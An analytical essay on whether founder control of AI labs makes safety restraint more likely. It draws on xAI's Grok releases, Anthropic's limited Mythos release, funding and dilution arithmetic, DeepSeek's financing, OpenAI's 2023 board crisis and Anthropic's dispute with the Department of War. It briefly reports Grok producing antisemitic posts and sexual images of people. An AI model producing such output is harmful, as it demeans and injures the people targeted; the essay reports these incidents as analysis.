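By these accounts, xAI was rushed by its founder, Elon Musk, and not by investors. Grok's low position in the app rankings bothered Musk, so catching up had personal value to him beyond the money (*B* in the earlier formula for when a founder releases a system).

Musk's control may also have made the release more likely. The largest AI companies typically placed strict limits on making or editing pictures of people, so an ordinary company in xAI's position would probably have been more careful. But David Evan Harris of the University of California, Berkeley, who used to work on responsible AI at Meta, told the Post that companies across the industry were loosening such limits as they tried to show that their user bases were growing. If so, companies without a controlling founder were also becoming less careful, and xAI was an extreme case.

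A defender of founder control could reply that Musk's handling of harmful sexualised images is a poor guide to what he would do about a catastrophic risk. Someone who thinks limits on images are censorship might still refuse to release a model that helps people make bioweapons. xAI's frameworks support this to some extent, because they provide for filters on dangerous biology and chemistry, while its rules on sexual content were permissive. But its safety team of two or three people was supposed to prevent the most serious harms, including cyberweapons, and a founder who feared such harms and answered to nobody could have hired more.

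### Faster releases after the scandal

xAI did improve its safety work in 2026. It advertised new safety jobs after the scandal. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, covers malicious use and loss of control, and also tests whether the model could help with weapons of mass destruction, hacking and harmful manipulation. The company's xAI's *Trust & Safety* page now promises a detailed card for each frontier model, which would have prevented the omission of July 2025.

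xAI did not slow down. On 28 June Musk said that its next model, Grok 4.5, was in private testing at SpaceX and Tesla, and he planned to release new models trained from scratch every month for the rest of the year, according to IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026). xAI's June framework requires a full risk assessment only once a year and makes smaller evaluations optional when xAI updates a model. xAI requires some evaluation before public release and can test every model thoroughly, but a monthly schedule leaves little time to study each one.

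Grok 4.5 came out on 8 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted that it was the first release since SpaceX had gone public. Musk held about 82% of the votes, so nobody could have hurried him. The roughly ten days of private testing were a kind of staged release, though Musk described the results in terms of performance, not danger. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* includes tests of honesty and sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users. In September, according to *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026), the company launched Grok 4.7 and said it had set records on two tests of whether a model blocks malicious requests, one for biology and one for hacking.

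Fast releases are not necessarily reckless. Musk compared Grok 4.5 to Opus, which Anthropic already offered. Withholding a model protects few people if customers can already buy one that is as capable, provided the new model's safeguards are about as good. Releasing Grok 4.5 is therefore weak evidence that Musk would release a model more dangerous than any on the market. It is better evidence against the idea that a founder who fears AI will slow down if he is free from investors.

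### Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered more dangerous than those on the market, only to selected organisations, which were to use it to secure their own software. Anthropic said the model was a leap in hacking ability. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was unsure how much better the model was in practice at finding them.

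On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The restriction on general access to this class therefore lasted about two months, giving defenders a head start and Anthropic time to prepare the safeguards.

This comes closer to restraint than anything xAI is known to have done. Anthropic limited sales of a valuable product, citing possible harm to others. Its motives may have been mixed, since calling a model too dangerous for the public also advertises how good it is. Two months is also a short time. A founder-controlled lab had considered the same approach. xAI's December framework allowed for it, giving the example of a model that trusted parties might use to defend against hackers.

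No Anthropic founder had enough votes to make the decision alone. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, owns about 2% of the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, and his six co-founders each own roughly as much. A trust controls who sits on the board.

Anthropic now plans to give its founders supervoting shares before it lists on the stock market. The terms are not final, but if the shares carry ten votes each and nobody else holds any, seven founders with 2% apiece would have about 62% of the votes, or about 9% each. If the founders voted together, outside investors could no longer outvote them. A founder who wanted to release or withhold a model would still have to persuade some of the others.

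The restriction does not seem to have deterred investors. A funding round in May valued Anthropic at $965 billion, more than OpenAI for the first time, while Mythos Preview was still unavailable to the public. Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $65 billion by the end of July. Investors may have expected a public version soon, so this doesn't show how they would react to a lab that gave up a product for years. But it suggests that a fast-growing lab can briefly delay a release without a founder whom nobody can outvote.

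### What so few cases can show

| Decision | Could one founder decide? | What the lab did | Danger known at the time | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, July 2025 | Musk, by inference | Released it without a system card | An earlier version's antisemitic posts; test results undisclosed | No sign of a delay for safety |
| Grok's image editing on X, December 2025 | Musk, by inference | Opened it to all users, then limited it in January after an outcry | Staff had warned of illegal sexual images | Less caution than most rivals |
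| Grok 4.5, July 2026 | Musk, with about 82% of the votes | Released it after about ten days of private testing, with a model card | General risk of misuse for hacking | Fast, but better documented |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | No | Gave it only to selected organisations | A leap in hacking ability | Short restraint without founder control |

The case of Grok's image tools is enough to show that founder control does not guarantee caution, even in a founder who has warned about AI for more than a decade. A lab can also hold back without founder control, as happened with Mythos.

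Neither case can settle whether founder control makes restraint more likely. If control tripled the chance that a lab holds back a risky model, from 10% to 30%, founder-controlled labs would still release such models 70% of the time, so a release by xAI would hardly be surprising. Three releases in a row would be stronger evidence against this effect, with a probability of about 34% if control has the effect and 73% if it doesn't. But Musk was in charge each time, so the three decisions are better evidence about him than about founders in general.

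The public record probably also misses some restraint. Journalists and prosecutors investigate releases that go wrong, but they may never learn about a model that a founder quietly cancelled. The public knows about Mythos Preview because Anthropic announced it and gave it to other organisations. If Musk or Sutskever had stopped a model before anyone outside the company saw it, the public might not know.

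## What happens to a founder's independence as the lab needs more capital?

A founder with supervoting shares can keep a majority of the votes through almost any amount of fundraising, but the lab still needs outside money to pay for compute. DeepMind's founders sold their company to finance its research, and OpenAI's founders gave up on being purely a nonprofit because they needed billions of dollars for computers.

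### How long the votes last

Suppose a founder starts with 60% of the equity and each funding round dilutes existing holders by 20%. After *n* rounds the founder owns 0.6 × 0.8ⁿ of the company. If the founder's shares carry *k* votes each and everyone else's carry one, the founder keeps a majority as long as

0.6 × 0.8ⁿ > 1/(*k* + 1).

| Rounds completed | Founder's equity | Votes at one per share | Votes at ten per share | Votes at a hundred per share |
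|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 93.8% | 99.3% |
| 1 | 48% | 48% | 90.2% | 98.9% |
| 8 | 10.1% | 10.1% | 52.8% | 91.8% |
| 9 | 8.1% | 8.1% | 46.7% | 89.8% |
| 18 | 1.1% | 1.1% | 9.9% | 52.2% |
| 19 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 8.0% | 46.6% |

With ordinary shares, the founder loses the voting majority in the first round. Ten-vote shares delay this until the ninth round, and hundred-vote shares until the nineteenth. Few start-ups raise money nine times before they go public or are sold.

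The 20% figure assumes that the lab's valuation grows as fast as its costs. A lab that raises $2.5 billion at a valuation of $12.5 billion, including the new money, sells 20% of itself. If it needs $6.25 billion a year later and its valuation, including the new money, is still $12.5 billion, it has to sell half. That round dilutes the founder's stake about as much as three ordinary rounds. A founder who has just announced that the lab's best model is too dangerous to sell could easily face a round like this. Even then, ten-vote shares would preserve the founder's voting majority if the lab had previously raised no more than five ordinary rounds.

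### How long the money lasts

A lab with $7 billion, the lower estimate of what SSI has raised, would run out of money in about 2.6 years if it spent $1 billion in its first year and increased its spending 2.5 times each year. The first two years would cost $3.5 billion, leaving $3.5 billion for a third year that would cost $6.25 billion.

The growth rate is an assumption, but SpaceX's recent spending grew almost that fast. According to Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing* (2026), the company's capital expenditure rose from $4.14 billion in the first quarter of 2025 to $10.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, a factor of about 2.4. At that rate, the imaginary lab would also have about 2.6 years. The comparison is rough because SpaceX also builds rockets and satellites, though AI accounted for $7.72 billion of the $10.1 billion.

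If the lab started with $14 billion instead of $7 billion, it would last only eight or nine months longer, about 3.3 years in total, because its fourth year would cost more than $15 billion.

When a lab is running short of money, an investor can make funding conditional on a launch date, a board seat or a veto over later fundraising. These negotiations start well before the money runs out. At the end of its second year, the lab in the example still has half its money, but that will last less than seven months at its planned rate of spending.

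The founder could also shrink the lab. If the lab froze its spending at the second-year level, the remaining $3.5 billion would last about 17 months. If it went back to $1 billion a year, the money would last three and a half years. Control is valuable here because directors who answered to investors would probably not accept a plan to shrink while a finished, profitable model sat unused, but they couldn't stop a controlling founder. Rivals would keep growing, though, and researchers who want to run large experiments may leave. The plan also fails if the lab has already promised to buy more compute than it can now afford.

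### DeepMind's sale to Google

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the London lab DeepMind, had trouble funding it at first. DeepMind had no product or revenue for much of its early life, and potential investors kept asking what it planned to sell. Google bought it in 2014, for $600 million according to Analytics India Magazine's *Google Turns Down DeepMind's Autonomy Bid*. Hassabis owned about 21% of DeepMind at the time. He and his co-founders expected the sale to give them the money to concentrate on science.

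Selling DeepMind to Google worked in one respect. Google paid for years of research on games and protein structures that brought in little money, and Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the protein work. A start-up that had to raise a new round every 18 months might not have been able to sustain that research.

DeepMind's founders no longer had any votes, and they spent years trying to recover some independence. They argued that DeepMind should have the same kind of legal structure as a nonprofit, since it might create AI too powerful for one company to control. The talks ended in 2021 without agreement. Executives at Alphabet, Google's parent company, reportedly considered AI too strategically important to let go, and pointed out that DeepMind's only customer was Google. British filings show that all of DeepMind's revenue in the five years to 2024, more than $7.8 billion,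 came from other parts of Alphabet. A legally independent DeepMind would therefore still have depended on Google for its income, at least at first.

In August 2026 Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive and became chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took charge and now reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Sen (2026) writes in *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* that employees saw the change as moving power from London to Google's headquarters in California.

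The founders had also tried to protect themselves by contract. According to the commentary *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, Hassabis sold DeepMind on the condition that nothing like Google's recent military agreement would happen. That agreement lets the US Department of War use Google's models for essentially whatever the government wants, including autonomous weapons. If that account of the sale is right, the condition failed after about twelve years. A seller can attach conditions to a lab's future use, but the buyer's managers decide how to interpret them unless someone else has the right and the money to enforce them.

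### OpenAI's change of form

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit, without shareholders who could demand a return. In November 2015, Altman emailed Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. OpenAI (2024) published this email and many others while Musk was suing it. OpenAI chose which emails to publish, so the selection may be biased in its favor, but they show in detail how the cost of compute changed the founders' plans.

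In June 2017 Sutskever reported that researchers could now spread a single experiment over hundreds of processors. He estimated that this had made the smallest computer cluster a lab needed to compete 10 to 100 times larger. A month later he asked for OpenAI's cluster to grow from 600 graphics processors to 5,000, which would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the next year. He thought OpenAI could eventually build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human abilities, with less than $10 billion of hardware. SpaceX invested more than three-quarters of that amount in AI in the first quarter of 2026 alone.

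By that summer Musk and the other founders agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit company. Musk wanted a majority of its equity, the job of chief executive and initial control of the board. He expected that control to shrink quickly to about a quarter of the votes on a board of 16. Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, came close to accepting, but on 20 September they wrote to him that the structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Nine minutes later Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay.

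Musk had a seat on the board, but there were no shares for him to vote. His leverage came mainly from having provided most of the funding. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) includes Brockman's notes of a later conversation, in which Musk said he hadn't expected to provide 70% of the cash donations. He also predicted that donors would "run to the hills" when they heard that OpenAI needed $10 billion.

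Brockman still hoped to avoid investors. In January 2018 he wrote to Musk that OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit and should not risk destroying the world in a race, because "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." But the plan would fail because people were more willing to invest than to donate. In the same email, Brockman reported "appetite for donations" and "very large appetite for investments" among the people he had spoken to. Musk wanted OpenAI to join Tesla, his car company, which would have given it a budget of a billion dollars immediately. The others refused, and he left in February.

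In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit company with capped returns for investors, under the nonprofit's control. Three months earlier, Altman had told Musk that OpenAI had enough money for about two years, even if it grew aggressively. Musk replied that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it", and that without a dramatic change it had no chance of staying relevant against Google. The founders were worried about keeping up with a much richer rival, and holding a majority of the votes would not have removed that worry.

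Investors did accept some unusual terms. According to a 2022 message that OpenAI published, the capped-profit structure let the board cancel all the equity if safety required it, yet people invested a great deal of money. OpenAI has since become a public benefit corporation, controlled by a nonprofit that owns equity in it worth about $130 billion. The nonprofit therefore has its own financial interest in the company's growth, though under its mission it is supposed to put other things first.

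### Buying chips from a shareholder

The companies that sell compute have become investors too. Nvidia's stake in SSI came with access to its newest computing platform. Nvidia also announced a "significant investment" in Murati's Thinking Machines Lab, alongside a partnership to deploy enough Vera Rubin systems to draw at least one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The two companies will design systems for training and running models on Nvidia's hardware.

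Murati's reported majority on the board would let her outvote a director from Nvidia, if there is one. It would not help her if Nvidia delivered chips late or offered a rival better prices. Switching suppliers takes time, especially once a lab's engineers have built their software around one company's hardware. A supplier that owns 5% of a lab may therefore have more influence than a venture fund that owns 10%.

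There is no public evidence that Nvidia has used this influence to hurry anyone's release. As with SSI, it can be patient while the lab keeps buying chips. So Nvidia might be content with a founder who keeps a finished model private for a year, but less content with one who stops training larger models. The decision to stop training larger models may matter more for AI safety.

Large compute deals also make it harder for a lab to shrink. If Thinking Machines has committed to paying for a gigawatt of equipment, Murati can't remove that expense by winning a board vote. The contract may let her postpone or cancel, but neither company has published the terms. Sutskever worried about this kind of dependence in 2017, when Musk was pressing OpenAI to join Tesla. According to Brockman's notes, Sutskever didn't want to be locked into a strategy that relied on one company.

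### DeepSeek's first outside investors

The Chinese lab DeepSeek avoided investors for longer than almost any other serious competitor. The Information (2026) reported that its founder and chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had paid for everything from his own fortune until spring 2026. A founder who is the only funder has no investors to persuade, so he can stay independent for as long as his money covers the lab's costs.

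In June DeepSeek raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reported that Liang supplied around 20 billion yuan himself. At a valuation of 400 billion yuan, outside investors got about 7.5% of the company for their 30 billion.

DeepSeek's outside investors got very little say in the company. According to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*, they had to invest through a limited partnership managed by the founder, Liang Wenfeng. They have no voting rights and can't sell for five years. The only exception was China's state-backed AI fund, which invested directly and kept its voting rights.

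A second round followed within months, and DeepSeek raised its target from 50 billion yuan to about 105.5 billion, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). The round valued DeepSeek at about 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion), and the new investors' partnership holds 17.3%. The Chinese technology site IT之家 put Liang's remaining stake at about 67.4% in *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026). Two more rounds of the same size would reduce his stake to below half. Liang could still keep control, because he owns 99% of the company that manages the partnership, and its 31 outside investors receive only an economic interest.

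DeepSeek's experience is the best evidence that a founder can raise a large sum without giving up votes, but it is less clear whether Liang gave up anything else. In May he told investors that DeepSeek wanted to work only on what would make its models more intelligent, according to one of Jiang's sources. That same month, The Information (2026) reported in a headline that the company was planning "revenue efforts" as it raised the money. Yicai Global wrote in November that attention had turned to whether DeepSeek could deliver commercial results to match its investors' expectations. That is a journalist's description of the mood, and nobody has reported that an investor demanded such results.

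Many of the new shareholders also want to do business with DeepSeek. Tencent and the battery maker CATL contributed the most to the second round, about 9.6% each, followed by China Mobile and an arm of Citic Securities. CATL has been trying to sell power equipment to AI data centres. IT之家 observed that together the investors could provide nearly all the computing supplies and commercial uses that a large model needs. A founder who held a model back would therefore disappoint his suppliers and customers as well as his shareholders.

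Liang did not use his control to slow down either. He said he wanted AGI, and he kept the power to pursue it in his own way. His terms would protect a cautious founder equally well.

### Can a sought-after founder dictate terms?

Investors sometimes compete so hard to fund a founder that the founder can set the terms. In April 2026 a valuation of $10 billion was under discussion for DeepSeek, and by November its investors had accepted one nine times as high. SSI reached a valuation of $32 billion without a product. On this view, the best-known AI researchers won't have to beg for money when their funds run low, because someone will always be willing to invest.

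This is a good reply as long as investors expect to get rich. They accept non-voting shares because they think the founder will build something extraordinarily valuable and eventually sell it. A founder who announces that it exists but won't be released gives them a reason to doubt that it will ever be sold. Some would stay out of loyalty or because they believed a safe version would follow. But the founder would have less bargaining power than before, when independence mattered most for safety.

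Good contracts still protect money that the lab has already received. DeepSeek's first investors can't vote Liang out or sell their shares before 2031, however disappointed they are. A cautious founder should therefore raise as much money as possible while popular, on terms like Liang's, and keep it in reserve. Liang may have done something like this, since DeepSeek probably hadn't spent most of the first round when it raised the second. The two rounds raised roughly $22 billion in total. That would last nearly four years on the spending path used earlier, which starts at $1 billion a year. This is enough for a long delay, but not for a permanent refusal by a lab that wants to stay at the frontier.

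A lab without customers can also spend less, as Sutskever argued when he defended SSI's budget. If doing without customers halved a lab's costs, $7 billion would last it about 3.3 years instead of 2.6, the same gain as from doubling its money. But a lab with customers has revenue. If sales cover half its costs, its money lasts just as long, and if sales grow as fast as costs, investors' share of the costs stays the same. A lab that avoids customers saves money early on, but its investors have to pay for all its later growth.

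DeepSeek ran for about three years on one man's money, which shows that a small, well-run lab can do a lot without investors. According to The Information, it sought outside money because Anthropic's Mythos alarmed it. If that is right, DeepSeek needed more money because a competitor had pulled ahead, even though Anthropic had kept the model off general sale. A founder can choose how much to spend, but rivals largely determine how much it costs to keep up. A founder would need less outside money if the lab found a much cheaper way to make progress, as Sutskever hoped, or if the founder accepted falling behind.

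### How SpaceX pays for xAI

Musk found another source of money for xAI by combining it with a company that had paying customers. SpaceX acquired xAI for shares on 2 February 2026, in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) treats both this deal and xAI's purchase of X in March 2025 as transactions between companies "under common control". This suggests that Musk already controlled xAI when it released Grok 4 and the image tools. Because he controlled both companies in the SpaceX deal, he needed no outside investor to set its terms.

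He had recommended much the same thing to OpenAI in 2018, with Tesla as the parent company providing the money. The arrangement is attractive because a controlling founder can move money from a profitable business to a speculative one without having to convince anyone that the speculative one will make money. SpaceX's satellite internet service, Starlink, brought in nearly 70% of the company's revenue in 2025.

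But Starlink did not earn nearly enough to pay for Grok. Morningstar reported that SpaceX's AI business lost $6.4 billion in 2025 and another $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026. SpaceX invested $7.72 billion in AI that quarter, more than its entire revenue of $4.7 billion. Its cash fell from $24.75 billion to $15.85 billion in three months, and it had $29.1 billion of debt.

SpaceX went public on 12 June and raised $75 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). Musk had long resisted a listing. He held about 85% of the votes and could have kept resisting, so he most likely agreed because he needed the money, although the listing also made him the world's first trillionaire and gave early investors a way to sell. At the first quarter's rate of investment in AI, $75 billion would last about 2.4 years, or about 1.6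 years if that investment grew 2.5-fold each year.

### Is a listed company freer?

In some ways a stock-market listing frees a founder. A private lab usually negotiates each round with a lead investor, who can demand a veto or a board seat. A listed company can sell shares to thousands of buyers who either accept the price or don't buy, and those shares can carry few votes or, as Meta plans, none. Some buyers have little choice. Under a new Nasdaq rule, SpaceX qualified to join the Nasdaq-100 index after 15 days of trading, and once it joins, funds that track the index have to buy its shares whatever they think of Musk's plans for AI.

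A stock market listing also helps a lab keep its staff, because they can sell their shares whenever the company's rules allow. Employees of a private lab may have to wait years for the company to be sold or listed, which gives them a reason to want that to happen soon. Gross left SSI for Meta, a listed company, and gained money that he could soon spend.

On the other hand, when a company is listed, investors judge its founder's decisions every day through the share price. If the company pays its staff partly in shares and the price falls by 19%, as Roblox's did in one evening, it has to give them about 23% more shares to provide the same value. Otherwise their pay falls and competitors can hire them more easily. This matters even to a founder who can ignore angry shareholders, because the lab depends on its researchers. A low share price also makes any new share sale more dilutive, which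 is one of the reasons Stein gave for managers to care about the current price. SpaceX also owes its lenders interest whether or not Grok earns anything.

Listed companies also have to disclose more. Days after SpaceX listed, SOC Investment Group, which advises union pension funds, complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. According to Bloomberg Government, the group objected that SpaceX's filing omitted the departure of most of xAI's co-founders between February and late March. It thought the departures should have prompted SpaceX to check whether xAI's assets had lost value. SOC could complain even though it owned no SpaceX shares and had no vote. A founder who shelved an expensive model would probably face similar questions about what the investment was now worth, and might have to answer them in public.

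A founder's independence probably depends less on whether the company is listed than on whether it earns more than it spends. Meta's advertising profits fund its virtual-reality division and could also cover the cost of shelving a model. SpaceX has to keep selling shares or borrowing as long as its AI spending exceeds what the rest of the company brings in, and the terms it gets depend partly on what investors expect from Grok. SSI, whose founders promised the most restraint, has no other business to fund it.

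## Who besides investors can force a founder's hand?

Employees, co-founders and governments can all pressure a founder whom shareholders can't outvote. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff overturned a board decision within five days. In 2026, the US government tried to cut Anthropic off from much of its business after the company refused to allow two military uses of its models. Founders can also change their minds, fall ill or die, and whoever then controls their votes may use them to protect a different policy instead of a cautious one.

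### OpenAI's staff against its board

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors fired Altman. They clearly had the legal power to fire him, because the nonprofit board controlled the company and no investor could vote the directors out. Helen Toner, one of the four, later testified that there was no single cause. She described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight, Fortune (2026) reported.

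Much of the detail comes from testimony in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026. Sutskever said he had been considering his concerns for about a year before the vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He also confirmed writing a memo to the board that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another.

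The board lost control of OpenAI over a single weekend. It made Mira Murati interim chief executive, then replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming company Twitch. By Monday Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman had jobs at Microsoft (Meyer, 2023, *OpenAI implosion provides high drama*). More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned and Altman came back. Many employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell some of their shares to investors at a valuation of around $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead after a mass departure.

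The remaining directors met Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever confirmed this in testimony reported in The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), and said he was "not excited" about the idea. He had avoided the internet for most of the weekend and did not know at first that Microsoft had offered to take in OpenAI's staff. He then changed sides and signed the letter. According to CTech, he testified that he had expected OpenAI to collapse otherwise.

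Altman returned five days after the board had fired him, and Toner, Sutskever and a third director, Tasha McCauley, lost their seats.

It's hard to know why so many people signed. Some were loyal to Altman, some presumably wanted the share sale to go ahead, and some may have signed because everyone around them had. The dispute also wasn't about a release, so we can't infer from it how staff would treat a founder who withheld a finished model. But it does show that legal authority over a lab gives little power if the people who build its models can leave together. Microsoft's offer mattered a great deal because OpenAI's employees could expect jobs there alongside their colleagues, which made leaving less risky than resigning alone.

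A controlling founder's staff can leave too, but they can't get the founder replaced. OpenAI's employees demanded that the directors step down and reinstate Altman, which the directors had the power to do. In a founder-controlled lab, only the founder can meet such a demand, so employees who object to a decision can either persuade the founder or leave.

That leaves a founder more room to be stubborn than OpenAI's directors had. In an October 2025 deposition, Sutskever recalled that when OpenAI's executives warned the board that the company might be destroyed, Toner answered that this could be consistent with the company's mission. Sutskever wasn't willing to accept that outcome. A founder who was willing to accept it and had all the votes could let most of the staff leave and keep a dangerous model unreleased. The lab would be much weaker, and the people who left would take what they knew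 to its rivals.

### Co-founders and recruits

Co-founders have the most influence before anyone has control. Altman testified that OpenAI's founders felt no single person should control AGI, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). They refused to give Musk control of the planned for-profit company even though he had donated $38 million to OpenAI. Once a founder has a majority, co-founders who disagree can do little except threaten to leave.

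Most of xAI's co-founders left between February and late March 2026, in the weeks after SpaceX acquired the company. One former employee connected the departures to safety concerns, but a merger also gives people ordinary reasons to leave, such as new managers or shares they can soon sell. Thinking Machines Lab lost its co-founder Andrew Tulloch to Meta in October 2025. In January 2026, Barret Zoph, its chief technology officer, and Luke Metz, another co-founder, returned to OpenAI. The reported board majority held by its founder, Mira Murati, did not prevent these departures.

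None of this visibly changed what the founders did. Musk released Grok 4.5 in July and planned a new model every month, and Nvidia still invested in Murati's lab. A founder with enough money can replace people, up to a point. The departures probably slowed both labs, which might matter more to a founder who is short of cash or depends on a few researchers for one central idea, as Sutskever may.

Departures can also shift the votes. Thinking Machines' founding team was reportedly due to get shares with a hundred votes each, but nobody has published the terms. If those shares become ordinary ones when a co-founder leaves, Murati's portion of the votes goes up. If people who leave can keep the extra votes, she might one day need the support of shareholders who work for her competitors.

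#### What a delay costs an employee

AI labs pay their researchers partly in shares, which are worth most if the lab sells something soon. Suppose a researcher expects to sell shares for $10 million when the lab launches its product, and wants a return of 20% a year for waiting and for the risk. If the founder then delays the launch by three years, the shares are worth $10 million/1.2³, or about $5.8 million, when the delay is announced. The researcher has lost $4.2 million, and a rival who offers about that much extra has a good chance of hiring them. The loss is bigger if the researcher suspects that the launch will never happen.

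A founder can ease this pressure by letting staff sell some shares to outside investors each year, without waiting for a launch. But those buyers have to believe in the eventual product too, so the founder still needs investors' goodwill. Paying staff more in cash uses up the lab's money sooner.

A founder can also hire people who agree with the plan. SSI told recruits from the start that it would sell nothing for years, so those who joined presumably cared less about a quick sale than most researchers do. By Sutskever's account, only Gross left for Meta. Hiring this way is probably a cautious founder's best protection against staff pressure, and it doesn't require giving up any votes. But a lab multiplying its compute by ten will want to hire many more people, and the later recruits may be less patient.

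Employees don't always push for speed. In the Anthropic case below, OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic, although their employers competed with it. A founder who wanted to release something reckless could lose staff over it, as xAI apparently did. Because staff can leave, they can restrain a reckless founder or put pressure on a cautious one, depending on whom the lab has hired.

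### Anthropic and the Department of War

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) use its models without restrictions. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives the fullest account of what followed in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sets out the facts neither side disputed.

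American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms barred military users from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans, but the company couldn't see what the department asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

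That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier if it preferred.

On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of military work. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government make companies supply what it considers essential to national defence, and compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits. Lin remarked that the first threat would have treated the company as a danger to national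 security and the second as essential to it.

Anthropic held out. On the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The formal designation was dated 3 March. On 4 March Emil Michael, who had negotiated for the department, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "we are very close here".

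More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they stood, would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

#### Two courts, two answers

Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled on 27 August that most of them were unlawful. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public and had given the company no chance to respond first. She also found that the statute, which deals with the risk of an adversary sabotaging a military system, did not apply to Anthropic. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. But Lin said the department was free to choose another supplier.

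Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second law, and a different court reviewed that decision. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority thought it reasonable to designate a company that had refused these uses, and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. Lin had seen undisputed evidence that Anthropic could not shut down a deployed model. Katsas's concern could still be valid despite that evidence, because a company could, before delivering a model, train it to refuse certain tasks.

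Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse argued that a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed rulings that had favoured the government in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

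The two rulings imply different consequences for a lab that refuses a use on its own authority. Under Lin's reasoning, the lab may lose the customer, but the government can't punish it for arguing in public by going after the rest of its business. The majority's reasoning in Washington allows the refusal itself to make the lab a security risk. Anthropic told the appeals court that the decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The trade association CCIA similarly complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

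#### What votes are worth against a government

Supervoting shares would have made no difference here, since a founder with every vote at Anthropic would have received the same ultimatum. They might have helped Amodei resist pressure from inside. Axios' *How Anthropic's Pentagon deal could get revived* (2026) reports that many people at Anthropic or advising Amodei thought a deal had been very close and were pushing him to revive the talks. A controlling founder could have safely ignored them. But Amodei, who owned about 2% of the company, had already refused the ultimatum without that protection.

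Some companies with controlling founders seem to have accepted the terms he rejected. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reported that xAI had recently signed a contract to bring Grok into classified systems, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted an analyst who said that Meta, Google and xAI had all been willing to allow any lawful use. Their founders may have seen nothing wrong with those terms, since reasonable people disagree about whether a company or an elected government should set such limits. Still, this is another case in which the lab that held back had no controlling founder. OpenAI, which has no controlling founder either, had a rough agreement with the Pentagon within a day of Altman's call on 25 February, The Decoder reported, citing The New York Times. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" but kept the right to build in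 technical safeguards.

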